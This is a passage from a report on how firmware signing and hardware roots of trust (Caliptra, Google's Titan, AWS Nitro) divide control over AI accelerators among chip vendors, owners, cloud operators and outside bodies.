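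A flag in the manifest determines whether Caliptra checks the vendor's signature on the list. The vendor can clear the flag but has to sign that decision. A vendor that clears it, in the words of the CHIPS Alliance runtime specification, "releases ownership of enforcing any specific FW". Caliptra always requires the owner's signature.

| What someone wants to do | Vendor's firmware signature | Owner's firmware signature |
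|---|---|---|
| Load Caliptra's own firmware | Required | Required |
| Load other firmware in subsystem mode | Required unless the vendor waives it | Required |
| Load other firmware in passive mode | Depends on the chipmaker's own secure boot | Depends on the chipmaker's own secure boot |
| Open the debug port on a production chip | Not used; separate debug keys | Not used; separate debug keys |

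The second row probably matters most for shared control. A chipmaker that added a licence check or a compute meter would more likely put it in the accelerator's main firmware than in Caliptra's. If the vendor had waived its signature, the owner could remove the check or meter without the vendor's approval.

Each manifest entry also has a flag that, when set, makes Caliptra skip the hash comparison for that piece of firmware. An attacker cannot set this flag without the manifest keys. But an outside party asked to co-sign a manifest would have to check the flags as well as the hashes, because Caliptra approves a flagged component whatever code it contains.

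### Replacing keys and retiring old firmware

The vendor's list can hold four ECDSA keys, plus either 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys. If someone steals the first ECDSA key, the vendor can sign its next release with the second and have each chip burn a fuse that revokes the first. Caliptra then rejects all firmware signed with the stolen key, including genuine older releases. The vendor cannot add keys to the list after manufacture. Switching keys also requires a full restart, because a live update must use the same vendor key as the firmware that started the chip.

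The specification lets each chipmaker decide who may burn fuses in the field. It requires some form of authorisation, since an attacker might otherwise use the fuses to disable chips. In practice the chipmaker would also need the operator's help, because the operator controls access to the machines.

The specification describes the owner's stored hash as covering a list of public keys, which "supports key rotation". A package has one slot for an owner's ECDSA key and one for a post-quantum key. It has no field for a number of required approvals, so putting five organisations' keys on the list would not make Caliptra require signatures from three of them.

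The fuses must allow a company to raise the minimum security version number at least 64 times, and the designers expect companies to raise it sparingly. A company can also permanently switch off this protection against old firmware, for example because a separate security chip manages firmware versions. The AliasFMC certificate shows that choice.

Firmware signatures do not expire. Suppose the vendor and owner both sign version 7, and later agree on a version 8 that restricts what the chip can do. The operator can reinstall version 7 unless the chip has raised its minimum version or revoked the vendor key that signed version 7. Anyone who negotiates a new restriction therefore also has to make sure the old firmware can no longer run.

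### Debug keys

Opening the debug port on a production chip requires the separate debug keys. For chips still in manufacturing, CHIPS Alliance specifies a simpler method that uses a 256-bit secret as a password.

At start-up, the MCU, the subsystem's second processor, copies the hashes of the production debug keys from the fuses into registers. Other parts of the chip can write to these registers until they are locked, so another component could substitute its own debug key. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* therefore requires the MCU to lock the registers, read the hashes back and halt if any has changed.

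### Transferring ownership

An owner that burns its key hash into a chip's fuses gains strong protection but makes the chip hard to resell. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* points out that the next owner cannot replace the hash without an expensive return to the manufacturer.

The Open Compute Project has published an alternative, which CHIPS Alliance is building into the Caliptra subsystem. The owner has a code key, which checks firmware, and a lock key, which authorises changes to the code key. The device is in one of four states.

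| State | Whose keys check firmware | After a power cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | The vendor's | No change |
| Volatile | The vendor's and the owner's code key | Returns to uninitialised |
| Locked | The vendor's and the owner's code key | Stays locked |
| Disabled | The vendor's; installing a code key first requires the lock key | Stays disabled |

The first party to install a key on an uninitialised device becomes its owner, without permission from the vendor or the previous owner. This avoids a lot of administration, but a thief could install a key before the intended owner does. The designers rely on attestation to reveal the wrong owner and on recovery procedures to remove that owner.

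To sell a locked device, the owner asks it for a challenge and signs the challenge with the lock key. The device checks the signature and erases the lock key. The code key disappears at the next power cycle, and the buyer can install new keys. The owner chooses in advance whether the challenge is a random number, the device's identifier or a fixed value. With a fixed value, one signature could unlock a whole fleet, which is convenient but risky if the signature leaks.

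Two features limit how much an outside party could rely on this system. A transfer resets the owner's minimum firmware version to the vendor's baseline, so an older release might become acceptable again. The vendor can also use an override key to remove the owner's keys without the owner's consent, which allows repairs when an owner has lost its lock key. Vendors may let owners disable the override when locking a device, but do not have to.

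The owner also depends on the vendor because the MCU's boot ROM passes the owner hash to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* explains that this ROM is specific to each chipmaker. If the ROM delivered the wrong hash, Caliptra would enforce the wrong owner. A verifier could detect the error from the certificate, but the owner could not correct the ROM.

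### A cloud company buys another company's chip

Suppose a cloud company buys AMD server chips that contain Caliptra, and AMD later fixes a flaw in the Caliptra firmware. AMD signs the new version, and the cloud company tests it, adds its own signature and installs it. If the tests reveal problems, the cloud company can withhold its signature and keep the old version. It could also write its own change, but the chips would not run it unless AMD signed it.

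Each company can therefore block new Caliptra firmware. Whether AMD can also block the chip's other firmware depends on the mode and on the manifest flag.

The cloud company's tenants do not sign firmware in this arrangement. Under the ownership transfer design, a tenant could hold the code key while the cloud company kept the lock key. The tenant would approve firmware during the rental, and the cloud company could take the machine back afterwards. If the cloud company also had to approve some of the firmware, the device would have to check a third signature, which the current design does not include.

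### A cloud company designs its own chip

If Google or Microsoft uses Caliptra in its own cloud chips, the vendor and the owner are the same company, which holds both keys.

If separate teams keep the keys, the dual signature can still stop a thief or a dishonest engineer, but not a chief executive who gives orders to both.

An outsider cannot tell this case from the previous one using the chip's attestation alone. The attestation identifies the vendor and owner keys the chip used, but two different keys may belong to the same company. Evidence of shared control would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or an audit of where the private keys are kept.

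### An outside body holds the owner key

The firmware owner does not have to own the hardware. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) defines the firmware owner as whoever controls what firmware may run, and notes that this party may not have bought the device or have physical possession of it. A regulator or an international body could therefore hold the owner key for chips in a private company's data centre.

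The owner's position suits such a body better than the vendor's, because nobody can waive the owner's signature on the manifest. Even so, the key would be worth little unless several other conditions held:

- The chip runs in subsystem mode, and its wiring holds back any firmware that Caliptra has not approved.
- The fuses or a locked ownership state fix the body's key.
- The vendor cannot use its override.
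- Nobody can open the debug port without the body's agreement.

Since each chip has only one owner, the company that bought the chips would lose its veto over new firmware. It would also need the body's signature for urgent firmware fixes, so the body would need staff who could review firmware quickly. The specifications make this arrangement possible but do not describe it.

### Several parties behind one signature

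The parties could avoid choosing a single owner by using threshold signing, which splits the owner key into shares so that a minimum number of parties must cooperate to sign. This produces an ordinary signature, so the chip doesn't need to be modified.

Suppose, for example, that the key is 42 and any two of three parties should be able to sign without anyone assembling the key. A trusted dealer picks a random number, 15, and gives party *x* the share 42 + 15*x*, so the shares are 57, 72 and 87. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because any other key could have given the same share with a different random number.

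Let a "signature" be the key multiplied by the hash of the firmware, and let that hash be 10. The correct signature is 420. Parties 1 and 3 each multiply their own share by 10, which gives 570 and 870, and combine the results:

(3 × 570 − 870) ÷ 2 = 420

Neither party has seen the other's share or calculated the key, 42. (This signature would be useless in practice, because anyone could divide 420 by 10 to find it.) Threshold protocols for ECDSA achieve the same thing with operations that outsiders have no practical way to reverse. The parties can also generate the shares together without a dealer.

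Post-quantum signing keys are harder to share than ECDSA keys. Threshold methods for ML-DSA are newer, and parties sharing an LMS key would have to make sure they never used the same one-time part of it twice. However, Caliptra requires both an ECDSA signature and a post-quantum one, so sharing only the ECDSA key would enforce the group's rule for as long as ECDSA remained secure. Whoever held the post-quantum key could also block new firmware by refusing to sign it.

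The same property allows a simpler arrangement for two parties, in which one could hold the owner's ECDSA key and the other the owner's post-quantum key. Caliptra would then reject any package that either party did not sign. The designers did not include the second signature to divide authority, however.

The Open Compute Project's ownership design also relies on the signing service to make sure that several parties agree. If one organisation ran that service and held the whole key, the others would have to trust it to follow the rules. Threshold signing splits the key into shares, so no single organisation needs to hold all of it. But in both cases the chip only checks the signature against a public key, so a verifier cannot learn from attestation how many parties approved the firmware, or whether one of them secretly has enough shares to sign alone.

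### What a refusal to sign can stop

If an outside body held the owner key and came to believe that a company was using its accelerators for something prohibited, it could refuse to sign any more firmware, but the accelerators would keep working.

If the company tries a live update without the body's signature, Caliptra reports an error and keeps running the existing firmware. A partial restart doesn't check signatures. A full restart does, but the old package still has its original signatures and passes, so the body can block new firmware but can't stop the company from running the old firmware.

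Refusing to sign puts some pressure on the company, which can no longer fix flaws or add features. But the pressure builds slowly, and known security flaws would remain unfixed in the meantime. This could harm the company's customers, or the body itself if it relied on the same chips for accurate reports.

Some other features of Caliptra come closer to a veto over use, but each has a limitation:

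- **Revocation and version limits.** Raising the minimum version or revoking a vendor key can block approved firmware at the next full restart. Someone has to get the command to each chip, and the company might not cooperate.
- **Certificate dates.** The owner can put an expiry date in the firmware package, and Caliptra copies it into the chip's AliasFMC certificate. A verifier that checks dates will reject the chip after that day. The boot ROM does not compare the date with a clock, so the firmware itself continues to run.
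- **Volatile ownership.** The owner has to supply its code key again after every power cycle. If it refuses, the device returns to the uninitialised state, in which the vendor's keys are enough and somebody else can become the owner.

Certificate dates could matter if, for example, a customer released the decryption key for its model only to chips with current certificates. The operator could still use chips with expired certificates for its own work.

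The parties could also agree to sign only firmware that stops running unless it regularly receives permission, as in the licensing scheme from *Resourced Authority*. The dual signature would then prevent either party from removing this licence check alone, unless the vendor had waived its signature on the manifest. Caliptra would protect the check, but the parties would have to design it themselves and deal with older releases that lacked it.

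### Who controls the design?

Control of Caliptra's design is separate from control of any chip. A 2025 presentation from CHIPS Alliance lists the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as the members of the technical committee. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote, so it takes three companies to approve a proposal and two to block one. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use the Caliptra trademark.

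Anyone may attend the weekly meetings, and anyone who signs a contributor agreement may submit code. The CHIPS Alliance project page lists the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use and modify it without paying or asking permission. A company that lost a vote could therefore build its own version. It might not be able to call that version Caliptra, because the subsystem's trademark rules require chipmakers to use the main hardware blocks unchanged.

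The founders have done much of the visible work so far. The version 2.1 specification credits 36 contributors: 12 from Microsoft, 10 from AMD, 8 from Google and 6 from Nvidia.

The committee can approve changes to the public firmware, but it cannot install them on chips already in use. Each chip's vendor and owner must both sign the firmware before the chip will run it. The committee also cannot change the boot ROM of an existing chip. It mainly influences future designs, including whether a later version of Caliptra might check signatures from more than two parties.

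Amazon is not on the committee, and none of the 36 contributors is listed as working there. It could still attend meetings, contribute code or use the design under the same terms as anyone else, so the two lists don't show whether any Amazon chip contains Caliptra.

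## How does Google secure the machines that hold its TPUs?

Google helped found Caliptra, but its servers also depend on Titan, an older chip that Google designed for its own use. Titan, a discrete root of trust, checks a machine's start-up firmware before the main processor can read it, and unlocks the credential the machine needs to receive work.

Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. It designed the logic in-house to reduce the chance of a hidden back door, as Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) explained in *Titan in depth*. It later contributed what it had learned to OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan among the projects Google uses in Titan chips, but does not name the generations that contain it. Anyone can study OpenTitan's design,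 but Google holds the keys that sign the firmware on its Titan chips.

### From power-on to a working credential

A processor normally reads its first firmware directly from a flash memory chip. On Google's boards, Titan sits on the connection between the flash chip and the processor, which can be a server's CPU, its BMC or a machine-learning accelerator.

1. Power reaches the machine. Titan holds the processor in reset, a state in which it cannot run code, and starts its own boot ROM.
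2. Titan tests its memory, including the ROM, for signs of tampering.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes the firmware's identity into Titan's keys, and loads the firmware.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the processor's boot firmware. The processor cannot read the flash until this check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the processor from reset.
6. The boot firmware measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the measurements go to Titan.
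7. If all the measurements match a stored policy, Titan decrypts the machine's credential and the operating system can use it.

The credential is a key pair with a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines in Google's network check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic.

Google prepares the credential in advance, whenever it updates a machine's software. Its automation systems send the credential system the software versions the machine should run. The credential system then requests an encryption key from Titan, which will use the key only if those versions start. It checks that the key carries the right policy, then issues a new credential, encrypts it with that key and stores the result, which Google calls a sealed credential, on the machine's disk.

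If the attacker in the earlier example changed one byte of boot firmware protected by a Titan chip, instead of the accelerator's firmware, step 4 would fail and the processor would stay in reset. An attacker might instead install an old, genuine kernel with a known flaw. Its signature would be valid, so the machine might start, but step 7 would fail because the policy requires a newer version.

These checks happen at start-up, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the operating system breaks into a machine that already has a working credential. Google aims to stop the attacker from keeping access after the next restart, and to make the stolen credential useless on any other machine by tying it to the local Titan chip.

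### How a Titan chip gets its identity

Each Titan chip receives its identity in a secure room at a contractor's factory. Nobody is in the room while the equipment runs. A second Titan chip, called a Scribe, powers up each new chip and sends it temporary firmware. The new chip checks the firmware's signature, generates a random secret and burns it into its fuses.

The Scribe never receives the chip's secret. This avoids a risk that Caliptra's designers also had to consider, that somebody could keep a copy of a secret generated by factory equipment. The Scribe collects only the matching public key and some other details, signs them, and sends them to a registry at Google. When a server later joins the network, Google's systems look for its Titan chip's public key in that registry.

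A thief who stole a Scribe would not get its signing key either, because the Scribe keeps the key only in memory that loses its contents without power. To recover the key, the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy from a Google service. A minimum number of Google staff must take part in setting this up when the Scribe first enters service.

Google already requires several people to approve the most sensitive steps. It keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline security device under similar controls. But all of these people appear to work for Google, as does whoever maintains the registry. An outsider would need Google's help to check whether a Titan chip was genuine.

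### Revocation and recovery

Titan can refuse firmware that Google has revoked, even if the firmware has a valid signature. This stops attackers from reinstalling a flawed release, and staff from doing so by accident.

If researchers find a flaw in the kernel, Google releases a new version, gives every machine a new credential sealed to that version, and revokes the old credentials. A machine that still runs the flawed kernel cannot unlock its new credential, so it receives no jobs or user data until Google's systems update it.

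The same method works for flaws in Titan's own firmware. Like Caliptra, Titan derives a series of keys from version numbers. Google can fix a flaw, raise the version number and seal the new credentials with a key that the flawed firmware cannot obtain.

Google also prepares for an attacker who damages firmware across many machines to make them unusable. One root of trust on each board keeps backup copies of the firmware for critical devices, and it connects to the other roots of trust through separate wires that still work if the ordinary network fails. On Google's latest boards, one working Titan chip is enough to rebuild the whole machine.

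Google can control machines faster through credentials than through firmware signatures, because a machine can keep running its old firmware if Google refuses to sign new firmware. If Google revokes a machine's credential and stops issuing new ones, the machine drops out of its cluster even though its firmware hasn't changed. In principle, several organisations could share the power to issue credentials, so that each could have a say in which machines stay in service. According to Google's published descriptions, only Google has that power. Google also writes the software that enforces the credential requirement, so sharing the power would achieve little unless the other organisations could check that software.

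### What Caliptra adds inside the chip package

Titanium is Google's name for the whole security architecture of its servers. It includes Titan, Caliptra, custom circuit boards, and separate processors that encrypt data on its way to drives and the network. Its designers trust only what is inside the chip package and assume that an attacker could tamper with any connector, cable or wire outside it.

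Titan is outside the processor's package, and Google's threat model includes an attacker who puts an interposer between the two to steal the decrypted credential. Caliptra makes this harder because it is inside the package. Google Cloud reports that newer machines with Titan use integrated roots of trust to counter this attack.

Titan controls access to the boot flash and can restore damaged firmware, while Caliptra identifies an individual chip and records what it booted. Google's key management service can use this record to decide whether a storage server may have the keys to its data.

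Google Cloud also credits Caliptra with blocking any firmware that Google has not approved. That description dates from September 2024, before the release of Caliptra 2.0, and version 1 could only record the firmware in the rest of a chip. The blocking probably comes from Google's other systems, which keep a server out of production if its attestation is wrong.

### Does any TPU contain Caliptra?

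Most of what Google has published about Titan and Caliptra concerns its servers in general. A server that holds TPUs has a host processor, a BMC and network cards, like any other server. Titan can protect those parts regardless of what is inside the TPU.

The clearest statement about TPUs is in Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service that runs AI models on private data from users' phones. Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware for this service, starting with Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Attestation for these machines relies on Titan and covers everything from the first updatable code to the operating system. The description does not mention Caliptra.

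| Description | What it covers | TPU generation | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud on Titanium, 2024 | Chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" | None named | Caliptra |
| Google Cloud on Titan, 2025 | Machine-learning accelerators, as an example of what Titan can protect | None named | Titan |
| Google on Private AI Compute, 2025 | The TPU machines in that service | Sixth (Trillium) onwards | Titan |

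None of these descriptions confirms that a particular generation of TPU contains Caliptra. The first row shows that Google considers TPUs suitable for it, and the Caliptra specification lists Google's cloud chips among those due to include it. The eighth generation was on sale by 2026, so some TPUs may well contain Caliptra already. But extending Titanium to a TPU doesn't prove that the TPU contains Caliptra, because Titanium has many parts and a machine need not use all of them.

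### Which insiders does Google guard against?

Google names three kinds of attacker in its threat model for Titanium:

- **An insider who can touch the hardware.** Technicians and contractors have good reasons to open servers. One of them could steal a drive, attach a debugging tool, or freeze a memory module so that it keeps its contents long enough to read elsewhere.
- **An insider with access to the software.** Developers, engineers and support staff could log in to customers' machines or install flawed firmware.
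- **An outsider who gets in remotely**, often by first taking over an employee's account.

Google's main defence against its own staff is to require more than one person for access. Employees have no access to its systems by default, and Google Cloud requires a reason and another person's approval before anyone can see customer data. For Google's most fundamental services, these rules apply even in an emergency, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*. Google calls the controls that remove people's direct access to production systems No Persons, or NoPe.

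An employee could also try to change the software. Most of Google's production workloads, including the fundamental services, run only programs that Google's systems have built from code in a trusted store, after another engineer has reviewed the code. A system called Binary Authorization for Borg enforces this rule. Borg is the software that assigns jobs to Google's machines.

Titan adds a check on administrators who already control a machine. It can sign log entries and number them with a counter that only goes up. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbers, and changing one makes its signature invalid.

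Google keeps some of its root keys offline in safes, and others in groups of computers that must agree before they act. The second method protects against the failure of one computer, but someone who could change the software on all of them would not need a colleague's consent.

Google says nobody can open a command line on the TPU machines in Private AI Compute or run arbitrary code on them by other means. It does not make the same promise about every TPU in its data centres.

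These controls protect customers from a dishonest employee. The threat model excludes Google's management, which could order the second person to approve, and the controls give no one outside the company a veto.

### What can a cloud customer check?

Companies that rent TPUs through Google Cloud can check them only in limited ways. The usual tool is confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's data in memory and prevents the host's software from accessing it. The customer works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on part of a physical server, and can request an attestation of the virtual machine.

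Google Cloud offers attestation for confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors. In some cases the processor signs the attestation report. In others, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a Google-managed software TPM signs it, so the customer still depends on Google.

TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* noted in November 2026 that Google's documentation ruled out attaching TPUs to these confidential virtual machines. An ordinary customer could therefore attest a confidential virtual machine, but apparently could not get a signed report on the TPU that did most of the computation.

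Google's cloud offers more to customers who rent Nvidia accelerators. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) announced wider support for confidential computing on Nvidia chips. One customer, Vertebrae, said it needed signed evidence about both the processor and the accelerator. The post also announced that Intel is available as an independent verifier for a service in which companies pool their data, so Google does not have to verify its own machines. It announced no equivalent for TPUs.

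The TPU 8tx, a Google system with confidential computing, followed on 9 November. It combines an existing TPU with AMD host processors, and AMD says it is the first cloud TPU system to offer confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). AMD's security technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before the TPU can reach protected memory. AMD also says that data and model weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU is working.

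Under this arrangement, a customer would need to trust both AMD's certificates for the host and whatever Google uses to identify the TPU, but this does not give AMD control over the TPU's firmware. TechRadar noted that key security details of the 8tx remained unpublished. It is not yet clear whether a customer can get the TPU's own measurements or only the host's assurance that the TPU passed its checks.

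### Private AI Compute and its outside review

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for phone features that need a larger model than the phone can run. A phone's request goes first to a front-end server, then through other servers that choose a TPU machine, and finally to the TPU. The intermediate servers use AMD's confidential computing. The TPU machines use what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which it says offers similar protection.

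Google promises that the data is unavailable to anyone except the user, "including Google". It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on 100 person-days of work by ten consultants.

The description of the system shows why the promise needs a qualification. The phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of a certain private key can read it, and a Google service called Keystore holds that key. Keystore decrypts data for a front-end server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for assigning jobs. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

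So the phone relies on Borg Prime having done the check. If Google made Borg Prime issue a false token, a modified server could pass copies of users' data to somebody else. Anderson and colleagues concluded that users have strong protection from dishonest insiders, but that Google could still expose their data if it decided to "as a whole organization".

They considered this unavoidable, because a chip needs access to the data it processes and its designer could always build in a way to leak that data. In theory, cryptography could avoid the problem by computing on encrypted data or by splitting the work among several companies so that none sees all of it. These methods can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but AI models need millions to billions of times more computation.

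The reviewers found 11 issues and rated none of them high or critical. Two of the three medium issues could let an attacker overload a server. The third could let someone inside Google work out who sent a request by comparing when a phone asked for permission with when a request arrived. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult.

Google shares control of one part of the system, the relays that protect the sender's identity by hiding each phone's internet address from Google. Two outside network companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, run these relays. Google cannot read the address from the connection without help from one of these companies, and the companies cannot read the requests or control what the TPUs do.

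The review also had limits. It covered the hardened TPU platform as part of a study of the overall architecture, which took 21 of the 100 person-days. The detailed work that followed was on software and settings. The review excluded AMD's confidential computing platform. To check that crashes did not expose data, the reviewers watched over a shared screen as Google staff caused them. They examined more than 370 connections to other Google services only lightly.

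Google records the hashes of the service's programs in a public ledger before it deploys them. The ledger makes it harder for Google to deny later that it approved a program. It does not show which program a server is running or what a program does. At the time of the review, an auditor could find that out only if Google granted access to its internal systems. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

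Apple has more control over its own service on Google's machines. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. It also promises to publish all the programs and give researchers access to live machines. If Google replaced the software, Apple's devices should refuse to send it any data. Google lists Titan, Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators among the hardware for this service, but not TPUs. Still, the arrangement shows that a tenant can veto the software that handles its data in Google's data centres.

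### TPUs in other companies' data centres

For years, Google rented out access to its TPUs but did not sell them. In July 2026, its executives described TPUs as the start of a hardware sales business, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. TPUs now run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its own cloud in 2027, according to Hale (2026) in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*.

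Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November, including those who rent TPUs in Google's cloud. Google also plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own buildings.

Tom's Hardware describes the TPUs as sold, which would make Meta the owner of those in its data centres, although the contract is not public. It is unclear from the reports on Oracle's plan whether Oracle will buy its TPUs or host machines that still belong to Google. A TPU's location alone is not enough to tell who owns it, because Google Cloud already keeps some of its own servers in other companies' data centres.

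Google, Meta and Oracle do not appear to have said publicly who signs the firmware on these TPUs. Google probably does, since it signs the firmware that Titan checks in its own data centres. A Titan chip's boot ROM accepts only Titan firmware whose signature can be verified with a public key fixed at manufacture, so a buyer could not replace that key if Google ships its usual boards. Google might instead have given buyers a different design or their own signing key.

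Who signs the firmware affects how Google and Meta divide control. If Google alone signs it, Meta could decide when to install an update but could not write its own. Google could not switch off the machines by refusing to sign updates. If Meta held a second key and the chips required both signatures, as Caliptra does for its own firmware, either company could block an update.

A similar question is who would issue the sealed credentials for TPU machines in another company's data centre. In Google's data centres, a TPU machine needs a certificate from Google to join its cluster. If a cluster at Meta used certificates from Meta, Google would lose its fastest means of taking a machine out of service. If the machines still needed certificates from Google, Google could stop hardware that another company had bought.

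Moving TPUs to another company's site also weakens some of their protection, because that company would be in charge of the guards, cameras and controlled entry that Google counts among the defences of Private AI Compute. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, has argued that the 8tx lowers the risk that a building's operators could reach sensitive data. To rely on that, a model's developer would need attestation it could check without trusting the building's owner. Google has not yet published enough detail to judge whether the 8tx provides it.

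## How does AWS use the Nitro System to control access to Trainium?

Amazon, which was not one of Caliptra's founders, uses its own system, called Nitro, to protect the servers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS rents out virtual machines and whole servers, both called instances, through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Every EC2 instance, including those with Trainium accelerators, runs on Nitro, according to Dotson (2026) in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*.

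Nitro puts AWS's management software and the customer's software on separate computers inside the same server. AWS introduced it in 2017. AWS launched a seventh generation of the hardware in December 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015, designs both Nitro and Trainium.

### Cards, controller, security chip and hypervisor

A Nitro card is a small computer with its own processor and firmware. The cards connect the server to the network and its drives, and encrypt the data that passes through them. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says that the encryption keys are readable only in the cards' memory, which neither AWS staff nor software on the main processors can access.

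The Nitro Controller card is the server's root of trust. It manages the other parts and is the only gateway to the AWS systems that start and stop instances. An encrypted drive attached to the controller holds firmware for the whole server.

Customers' work runs on the main board, which has ordinary Intel, AMD or Amazon processors. The Nitro Security Chip sits on this board and operates under the controller's direction. It controls when the processors can start and intercepts every attempt to write to the board's permanent storage.

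The Nitro Hypervisor divides a server into virtual machines. It has no command line, network software or general file system, so an attacker who broke into it would find few tools. Customers can also rent a whole server, known as a bare-metal instance, which runs without the hypervisor.

### How a Nitro server starts

1. Power reaches the server. The security chip holds the main processors and the BMC, if there is one, in reset.
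2. The controller's boot ROM measures and verifies the controller's early firmware.
3. If nothing has changed, keys locked in a TPM let the controller decrypt the data it needs to continue.
4. The controller checks the main board's firmware, including the first code that the main processors will run.
5. The controller tells the security chip to release the processors and the BMC.
6. If the server will run virtual machines, the controller gives the main board a clean copy of the hypervisor through what looks to the board like a read-only drive.

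If an attacker changed one byte of the main board's firmware, the controller should detect the change at step 4 and leave the processors in reset. A change to the controller's own firmware would stop the process at step 3, because the data would stay encrypted. AWS then takes the server out of service.

This resembles the start-up of a server with Google's Titan, but the Nitro Controller also goes on managing the server and its connections afterwards.

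The security chip matters most for bare-metal instances, where a customer controls every processor on the board and might try to plant firmware malware that could attack the next customer. The chip prevents the main processors from changing firmware, so updates have to go through the controller.

### Where Trainium attaches

The Nitro hypervisor assigns accelerators to a customer's virtual machine and handles some of their hardware errors. Nitro therefore treats a Trainium accelerator as a device inside a server it already controls.

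AWS is less clear about what checks the accelerator's own firmware. It says the controller manages the firmware on the server's other components and verifies "all other system firmware" at start-up. This may include Trainium's firmware, but AWS does not name it there or describe a root of trust inside the chip. The chip might check a signature itself or rely on the controller.

AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* reported that AWS said in April 2024 that no Amazon employee could access data customers send to an accelerator, including Trainium. AWS also set a goal of encrypting every externally accessible link between the devices in an AI system, and said that Trainium2 would support an end-to-end encrypted flow. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, repeated that the protection extends to AI accelerators but did not explain how AWS encrypts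 the links between Trainium chips.

Someone with physical access to the hardware might target those links or the accelerator's memory. AWS says it always encrypts an instance's memory on recent AMD, Intel and Amazon processors. That statement covers the host's memory, and AWS does not mention memory attached to accelerators in it.

### What AWS staff can and cannot do

AWS says there is no way for any person or system, even an operator with the highest privileges, to log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory or access customers' data on encrypted drives.

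Staff instead use administrative interfaces that accept a limited set of commands. These commands let AWS start, stop and reset machines, change their configuration, install signed updates and collect operating data. None of them returns a customer's data.

According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the controller waits for authenticated commands from AWS and never starts an outbound connection, while the hypervisor waits for commands from the controller. If the hypervisor tried to initiate communication, EC2 would treat this as a flaw or a break-in and alert staff.

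The design makes subtle faults on production servers harder to debug. Engineers cannot log in to investigate, so they may have to ask the customer to help reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware.

These restrictions keep data confidential but leave AWS in control of the machines, so AWS can stop a Trainium workload even though its staff cannot see what the workload computes. The restrictions also make it harder for AWS to check on its tenants. If a customer had agreed not to train a certain kind of model, AWS would have to look for violations using external evidence, such as how many accelerators the customer used and for how long.

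AWS supports its claim in four ways.

| Support | What it adds | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff have no login or command that reveals data | AWS built the system as described and will not change it |
| Logging | Every administrative request leaves a record | AWS keeps the logs and watches them |
| Contract | The AWS Service Terms include the restrictions | The customer would find out about a breach |
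| Outside review | NCC Group examined the design | The real system matches the design |

The contract is the only one of the four that binds AWS as a company. It cannot prevent a breach, but it might give a customer a legal claim after one.

### Who can change Nitro?

The restrictions last only as long as Nitro's software enforces them, and AWS writes and signs that software. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* sets out how a change reaches the servers:

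1. An engineer proposes a change. Significant changes also go through a security review by both AWS's independent security team and the EC2 engineers.
2. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews it, along with an experienced EC2 engineer from a programme called Change Management Bar Raiser.
3. A central service runs automated checks that engineers cannot bypass.
4. An automated pipeline builds and tests the software, then signs it. The private key is accessible only through this pipeline, which logs each use.
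5. A deployment system installs the new version in waves across AWS's locations and reverses the change if it detects a problem.

So every change needs at least two reviewers besides its author, and no engineer can take the signing key and use it elsewhere. Like Google's code reviews, these controls protect against a dishonest employee but not against AWS's management.

If AWS's management ordered a version of the hypervisor that copied customers' memory, the reviewers might refuse or alert the public, but the hardware would accept that version once the pipeline had signed it. AWS can update the hypervisor and the cards while customers' work continues, with almost no visible effect. This helps with urgent security fixes, but it also means that an interruption would be unlikely to alert customers to a harmful update.

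### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, which later reviewed Google's Private AI Compute. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French version of the resulting report, describes several weeks of discussion and analysis, with further planning and review over several months.

The consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and watched some material over a shared screen. They read internal design documents on an AWS system and kept no copies. They then assessed seven claims:

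- AWS employees cannot log in to the underlying host.
- Administrative interfaces cannot access customer content on the host.
- Employees cannot access customer content on instance storage or encrypted remote drives.
- Employees cannot access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Administrative interfaces always require authentication and authorisation.
- AWS always logs access to these interfaces.
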